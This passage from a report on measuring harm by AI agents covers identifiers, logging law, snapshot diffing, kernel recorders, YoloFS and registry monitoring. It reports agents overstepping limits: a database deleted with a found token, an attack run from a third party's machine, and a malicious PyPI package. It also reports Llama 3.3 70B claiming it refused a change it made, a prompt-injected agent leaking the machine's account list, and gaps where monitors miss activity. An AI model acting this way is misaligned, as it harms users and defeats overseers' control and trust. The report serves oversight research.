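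Complaints, like the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, leave out harm that nobody noticed. Identifiers would be more useful for the random checks described earlier, because researchers could ask the relevant services for every record of the sampled sessions. Researchers would still miss harm on users' own disks and at services that do not store identifiers or refuse to share their records.

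### How widely do agents use identifiers?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and their documentation. For 21 agents, it found no documented policy of telling users or other parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents used browser-like user-agent strings and home or local internet connections, which made their traffic resemble a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

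These figures count products, so they do not show what share of agents' requests are signed. One popular product could account for many of those requests. The index covers products from 2025, and newer agents may have different policies. It does show that signing was possible in a widely available product and that most of its competitors had not adopted it.

Some companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. According to the index, BrowserUse advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". An agent that identifies itself may meet more blocked pages, and its users may switch to one that doesn't. Websites could change this incentive by giving identified agents faster or more reliable access, which both *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems* suggest in some form.

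The technical standards are also unfinished. Meunier and Major's 1 September 2026 version of the signature proposal is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of existing standards and products, found that no technical standard covered the full process of delegating authority to agents. A website may therefore be able to verify the company behind a request but not the chain of permission from a person to an agent and then to any other agents that agent starts.

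### What record-keeping does the law require in December 2026?

The main logging duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these obligations begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

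As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. The logging article does not specifically require a record of changes in outside systems, so a detailed log of tool calls could plausibly comply even if it left out refund A.

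Many agents will remain outside these rules even after 2027. Neither a shop's refund agent nor a general coding agent obviously belongs to any of the high-risk areas. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly.

Other parts of the Act already apply, but they require different kinds of records. Providers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation since August 2025. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also document and report serious incidents. These reports do cover effects, but providers cannot report incidents they never hear about.

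Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could form part of this disclosure. But a notice that "this is an AI" does not identify which session to investigate, and when an agent sends a request to a payment service, there may be no person to notify.

Older industry-specific rules may be more useful for finding harm. Chan and colleagues cite US regulations that require brokers and dealers to make and preserve certain records. Such rules apply to the business activity, so they presumably cover a trade whether a person or an agent places it. The records can document the effect well without showing that an agent caused it or what its user had asked for.

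A record also does not establish who has to pay. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The lamp shop might prove exactly how it lost the $40 and still have to argue with the deployer and the payment provider over who should bear the loss.

### Would the records give companies and governments too much power?

Activity logs can expose users' private lives as well as agents' mistakes. If people delegate their correspondence, shopping and finances to agents, the logs will largely record what those people do. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse this information, particularly because many people's activities pass through a single deployer. Identifiers add a further risk because websites that receive the same identifier can combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies. A session that lasts for months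 could reveal a great deal about its user.

Recording less would partly address the privacy problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the short log worked as well as the full one for the question they had chosen. In the refund example, the payment provider already has to record its refunds, so the session identifier would be the only new information. Using a new identifier for every session would also make it harder to follow one person over time. But a company has to decide what to record before it knows which questions investigators will ask, so it may leave out information they need.

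It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. Chan and colleagues note that some harm becomes apparent only after an agent has stopped running, so logs might have to be kept long after that. Keeping them conflicts with the no-logging agreements that AI companies offer business customers. A sensible compromise might be for customers to hold the detailed logs themselves and release particular entries after an incident. This would help a shop that wants to find its missing money, but it would not help a victim if the customer holding the logs wanted to hide what happened.

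Identifiers could also strengthen the largest companies. If banks and websites accept only agents from a few approved deployers, users will have to use one of them, even if its logging is intrusive or its agents work badly in their language. People who run their own agents could lose access to important services. Companies that check identifiers for many websites could gain a lot of influence over which agents can use the web. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026.

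Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates for secure connections, as a possible model for avoiding this. A similar body could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. Services could also require identifiers only for risky actions. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that agents without identifiers should still have access, perhaps with a limit on their number of requests. These safeguards seem reasonable, but they leave more activity outside the records. A strict requirement would reveal more harm, but it would also give more power to whoever enforces it.

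### Forged, missing and borrowed identities

An identifier that anyone can copy may be worse than none, because it can lead investigators to an innocent user. *IDs for AI Systems* describes three ways to attack an identifier. Someone could alter it on the way to the service, invent one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invention. The deployer has to bind a genuine identifier cryptographically to the request to prevent someone from reusing it. The paper advises investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence even with these protections, since attackers can steal keys and users can lend their identifiers to others.

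A genuine identifier also does not show that the agent is safe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Agents could have the same problem if dubious operators are especially keen to get a certificate that makes them look respectable.

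Missing identifiers matter more for estimates of harm because malicious users have good reason to leave them out, while careful companies have reasons to include them. Researchers who measure harm only among identified agents will probably get a rate that is too low for agents as a whole. Services can detect some unidentified agents by their technical traces, and people can report incidents involving them, but without an identifier there may be no way to find the deployer or the transcript.

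An agent can also act under somebody else's identity. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. To the hosting company, such a request can look like one the customer had authorised. The log entry would name someone who had never approved the deletion, and anyone relying on the log might blame the wrong person.

Services could reduce this risk by requiring both an access token, which shows what the sender may do, and a signature, which shows who the sender is. They could then reject an agent that presents a token meant only for a human administrator. Software outside the agent's control has to add the signature so that the agent can't remove it. This protection fails if the agent gains control of another computer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran much of the attack from a third party's machine, where OpenAI had no software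 to sign their requests.

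## What can monitoring in the environment see, and at what cost?

Activity logs and agent identifiers help only if someone records the right fields. Environment-side monitoring observes the systems an agent acts on, regardless of what the model reads or writes. Researchers can compare those systems before and after a session, record operations as they happen, or use the records of the outside service that received the action. The lamp shop's second refund would have shown up in a comparison of the charge before and after the session, or in the payment provider's ledger, but not in a recording of operations on the agent's own machine.

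### Comparing snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the environment's state at one moment. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used snapshots to look for damage in 2,128 test runs in which nine models worked on simulated customer-service and IT-support databases.

For each run, Khurdi's software loads a fresh database and the agent does its task. The software then copies the whole database before the test environment deletes everything. It uses identifiers to match rows in the copy to rows in the starting version, ignores columns that differ in every run, such as timestamps, and lists the remaining differences. It then checks these against a specification, written in advance for each task, that defines which changes count as damage.

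In one task, the agent was supposed to stop before an irreversible change because a review board had not approved it. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B reported that it had refused but made the change anyway. Khurdi argues that a transcript-based grader would score these runs as safe. A grader that relies on the closing message probably would, but the transcripts presumably also contained the tool calls that changed the database, so a careful reader could have noticed the change.

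The comparison has to cover the whole database. The benchmark's original checks for this task covered only two columns. In 21 of the task's 58 harmful runs, the agent left the change's status alone but altered something else, such as the implementation plan, and all 21 passed those checks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar comparison for 507 business tasks. That comparison also catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

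Both benchmarks depend on somebody deciding beforehand what a correct result looks like. Real sessions have no such list, and a difference between two snapshots does not show whether the user wanted it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) puts this formally. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* is the set the user authorised, including routine bookkeeping, then the unauthorised changes are

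*W* \ *A*,

meaning everything in *W* that is not in *A*. The paper takes *W* from the agent's tool calls, but a study based on snapshots would need *A* just as much. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", and the mailbox contains two emails from Alice with that subject. The agent forwards one. The mailbox then shows one forwarded email, as requested, although the agent only guessed which one the user meant.

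The paper tested 11 models on 201 office tasks with traps like this. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. If a request is ambiguous, the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking for clarification as unauthorised. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate falls to 4.1%. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as unauthorised.

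Researchers also need snapshots from the original session, because rerunning a customer's session in a copy of the environment may not reproduce what happened. In Khurdi's experiment, no task led to damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in five of 32 runs, so a single rerun of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time.

### Recording operations as they happen

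Two snapshots show only the net change between them. If an agent creates a file, sends it somewhere and then deletes it, the snapshots match. A recorder in the operating system can capture each step.

Two recent recorders use eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that runs small monitoring programs when chosen events occur. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the programs an agent starts, the files it opens and its network connections. It also captures the agent's exchanges with the model by reading them on the agent's machine before encryption or after decryption. To connect the two kinds of record, it traces each program back to the agent that started it, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matches file names, web addresses or commands in the reply with those in the events.

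In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. The recorder captured the sequence from the web page to the transfer, and a second model identified it as an attack. A before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the theft, since copying the list did not change it. This was one staged attack, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average and by 4.9% in the worst case.

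*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which a file written by an agent later affects an unrelated program. Its recorder marks the agent's process (a running program). The mark spreads to every process that a marked process starts, every file that a marked process writes to, and every process that later reads such a file. When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark too.

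To test this, Cui and colleagues had an agent's script write and rename a file, which a separate program on the machine then read. Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, did not connect the later steps to the agent. The new recorder reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four configurations. In a separate stress test, it increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

### YoloFS holds changes until the user accepts them

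Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk, to prevent file misuse. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged, but the agent sees the new version as if it had been saved normally. A journal records every creation, deletion and renaming. The real files change only when the user reviews the list of changes and commits it, and the agent cannot commit its own changes.

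YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Returning does not erase the journal, so investigators can still see the abandoned changes.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can prompt the user for permission before it allows access to a file. The prompt shows the file rather than the command, so in the malicious build described earlier, the user would have to decide whether a program may read the login key, instead of whether to approve an ordinary build command.

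Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on their 11 small projects with destructive commands. Without YoloFS, Claude Code had caused damage in ten of them. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In one project, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted two files. The agent remarked that this seemed unusual for such a tool and went back to the earlier snapshot.

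In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, an installer replaced the user's settings with defaults, and a repair tool rewrote two settings files. All these changes were still awaiting the user's review, so the user could have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether a person would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing folder easy to spot. In a later speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to read through.

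The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex without YoloFS interrupted just as rarely as Claude Code with it, and succeeded in every task. The "user" was a program that approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the interruption figures measure how many questions the user received, but not how good the answers were.

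YoloFS has little effect on speed. Reading and writing a staged file was within about 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, and the kernel work took about the same time apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the commit. The main limitation is that YoloFS runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it cannot hold back an email or a refund.

YoloFS would also change the behaviour that a prevalence study is meant to measure. An agent that receives a list of its side effects may correct them, as this one did in eight projects, so the study would underestimate the harm that agents cause without YoloFS. Researchers could hide the lists from the agent but still hold its changes for the user, which would protect the files and keep the agent's behaviour closer to normal.

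### Monitoring by the service that receives the action

A bank or package registry can monitor agents without installing anything on their machines. It receives a request, identifies the account that sent it, carries it out and records the result. It can then check the result against its own rules, for instance by scanning a new package for malware, and block or reverse the result.

PyPI's records of the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 show how much a service like PyPI can find out. Hakan (2026) explains in *Edition 14* of a newsletter how to retrieve them from public sources. An account named "skydev-mirror-7719" created the package, mlflow-ui, on 18 July, and PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Public statistics show 19 downloads that day through Python's standard installer, compared with about 778,000 for mlflow, the genuine package it imitated.

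None of these records showed that the account belonged to an AI agent. Outsiders identified the package as Anthropic's only after the company disclosed the incident on 30 July and they could search for a package that matched Anthropic's description. As Hakan points out, this method only works for someone who already has some idea of what to look for.

It is less clear how PyPI caught the package. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the removal as automatic. But in January, Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* (2026) had described PyPI as checking packages after someone reported them, and planning to review every upload automatically. Hakan also reported in a newspaper story that someone from Vienna stopped the package. These accounts are compatible if a person's report triggered an automatic quarantine. In that case,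 PyPI's monitoring depended on somebody noticing the package, and it could miss harm that nobody reports.

### What remains out of view

| Can it show... | Snapshots | Operation recording | The service's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on other systems? | No | At most the outgoing connection | Only at that service |
| Data the agent read but did not change? | No | Yes, if it records reads | Yes, if the service logs reads |
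| Effects after the session? | Only with a later snapshot | Yes, while the recorder is running | Yes, if they reach the same service |
| Intent? | No | Only if it also captures the model's text | No |

The recorders' omissions matter more than the table suggests. YoloFS logs file accesses that it refuses or asks the user about, but not reads that an existing rule allows. An agent could therefore read a private file in a permitted folder and send it elsewhere without leaving a log entry. Cui and colleagues' recorder does not yet cover network connections or some faster ways of reading and writing files. It also ignores operations that fail, so it would miss an agent's failed attempt to open a forbidden file.

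Delayed effects are hard to catch with snapshots because nobody knows when to take the second one. Setia and colleagues' state judge missed a keylogger for this reason. A recorder can keep running until the effect occurs. In one of Cui and colleagues' runs, an independent program tried to read an agent's file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work, and the recorder linked the attempt to the agent. But the recorder keeps the marks it uses to make such links in memory, so they are lost when the computer restarts and sometimes when memory runs short.

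### Who caused the change?

If two colleagues, a backup script and five agents work in a shared folder for an hour, comparing snapshots from before and after can show that a file is gone, but not which of them deleted it. The Cursor user whose files disappeared while five agents were running had this problem. Existing filesystems with snapshots do not solve it, because they combine everyone's changes to a folder. YoloFS gives each agent session its own version of the files, so it can attribute every staged change to a session.

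Databases and live services seldom work this way. To connect a change in them to a session, researchers need an unbroken series of records.

| Connection | What to record | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Session to tool call | The call's identifier | The harness repeats a request without recording it |
| Tool call to process | The process number and start time | The computer reuses the number, and the record has no start time |
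| Process to the processes it starts | Each new process and its parent | The recorder starts too late |
| Process to file | The file's internal number, and its contents before and after | Someone renames the file, and the record has only its name |
| File to a later process | Each read | The recorder loses its marks |
| Request to an object at an outside service | A session identifier that the service stores | The service stores only the account |

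*Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that keeps most of these connections for agents that run inside it. The software links each model call to the tool, system call, approval, resource and event that followed, and it reports which links are missing. It does not track the rest of the computer, so it could not identify a colleague or a backup script as the cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain. It also found that the systems' published descriptions do not show that their records would reveal tampering.

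Attribution can also link agents to events they did not cause. Under Cui and colleagues' rules, a backup program that reads one file from an agent gets the agent's mark, and so does everything the program writes afterwards. This is sensible for security staff who want to miss nothing, but a prevalence study using these rules would count harm that no agent caused. Attribution by timing has a similar weakness. If two agents receive replies within half a second of each other, either could have caused an event just afterwards, unless the process or the file name shows which one did.

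### Could a prevalence study use these methods on real traffic?

An AI company could most easily begin monitoring with its own staff, because it controls their computers and already has the transcripts. It could record operations on every machine, take full snapshots for a random subsample of sessions, and give reviewers the changes and the user's request. The reviewers would need the request to decide what the user had authorised, so monitoring would supplement transcripts and not replace them. The resulting rate of harmful behaviour would apply only to agents used by that company's staff.

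Other employers could do the same on work laptops, but they would miss agents that run in a data centre. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a way to find unapproved agents on company computers, excludes data-centre agents because they leave no trace on the laptop. The company that hosts these agents could take snapshots of the virtual machines they run on.

The user and the owner of the machine would both need to agree to the monitoring. The records may also contain other people's information, such as a colleague's files in a shared folder or customers' details in a database, and asking all those people for consent is hardly practical. Zheng and colleagues' method is especially intrusive because it captures everything the agent sends to the model. PyPI publishes its change records, so researchers can use those freely. For payment records, they would need the cooperation of the bank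 and the account holder.

A developer that sees only API traffic cannot load a recorder into the customer's operating system, copy the customer's database before a session or search the payment provider's ledger. A developer that also supplies the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, could offer an optional recorder that runs on the user's machine. But loading an eBPF program requires special permissions, and a Linux recorder would leave out most people with Windows or Mac computers. Customers could also run the comparison themselves and report only whether they found an unauthorised change, which would reveal much less about their business.

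No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated how often agents cause harm in ordinary use by monitoring the machines or services they act on. The overhead figures above come from prototypes in controlled tests, so they exclude the work of obtaining consent, storing the records and reviewing the changes.

The closest study is probably *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions with more than two million tool calls. It compared the sessions with the code that developers saved to their projects to work out which parts were written by a person and which by an agent. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote virtually all of the saved code. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier result from this work that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version. This method connects transcripts with a small part of the world state,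 but a project's saved history leaves out files elsewhere on the computer and any that the developer has told it to ignore. It would not show a deleted photo collection or a stolen password.
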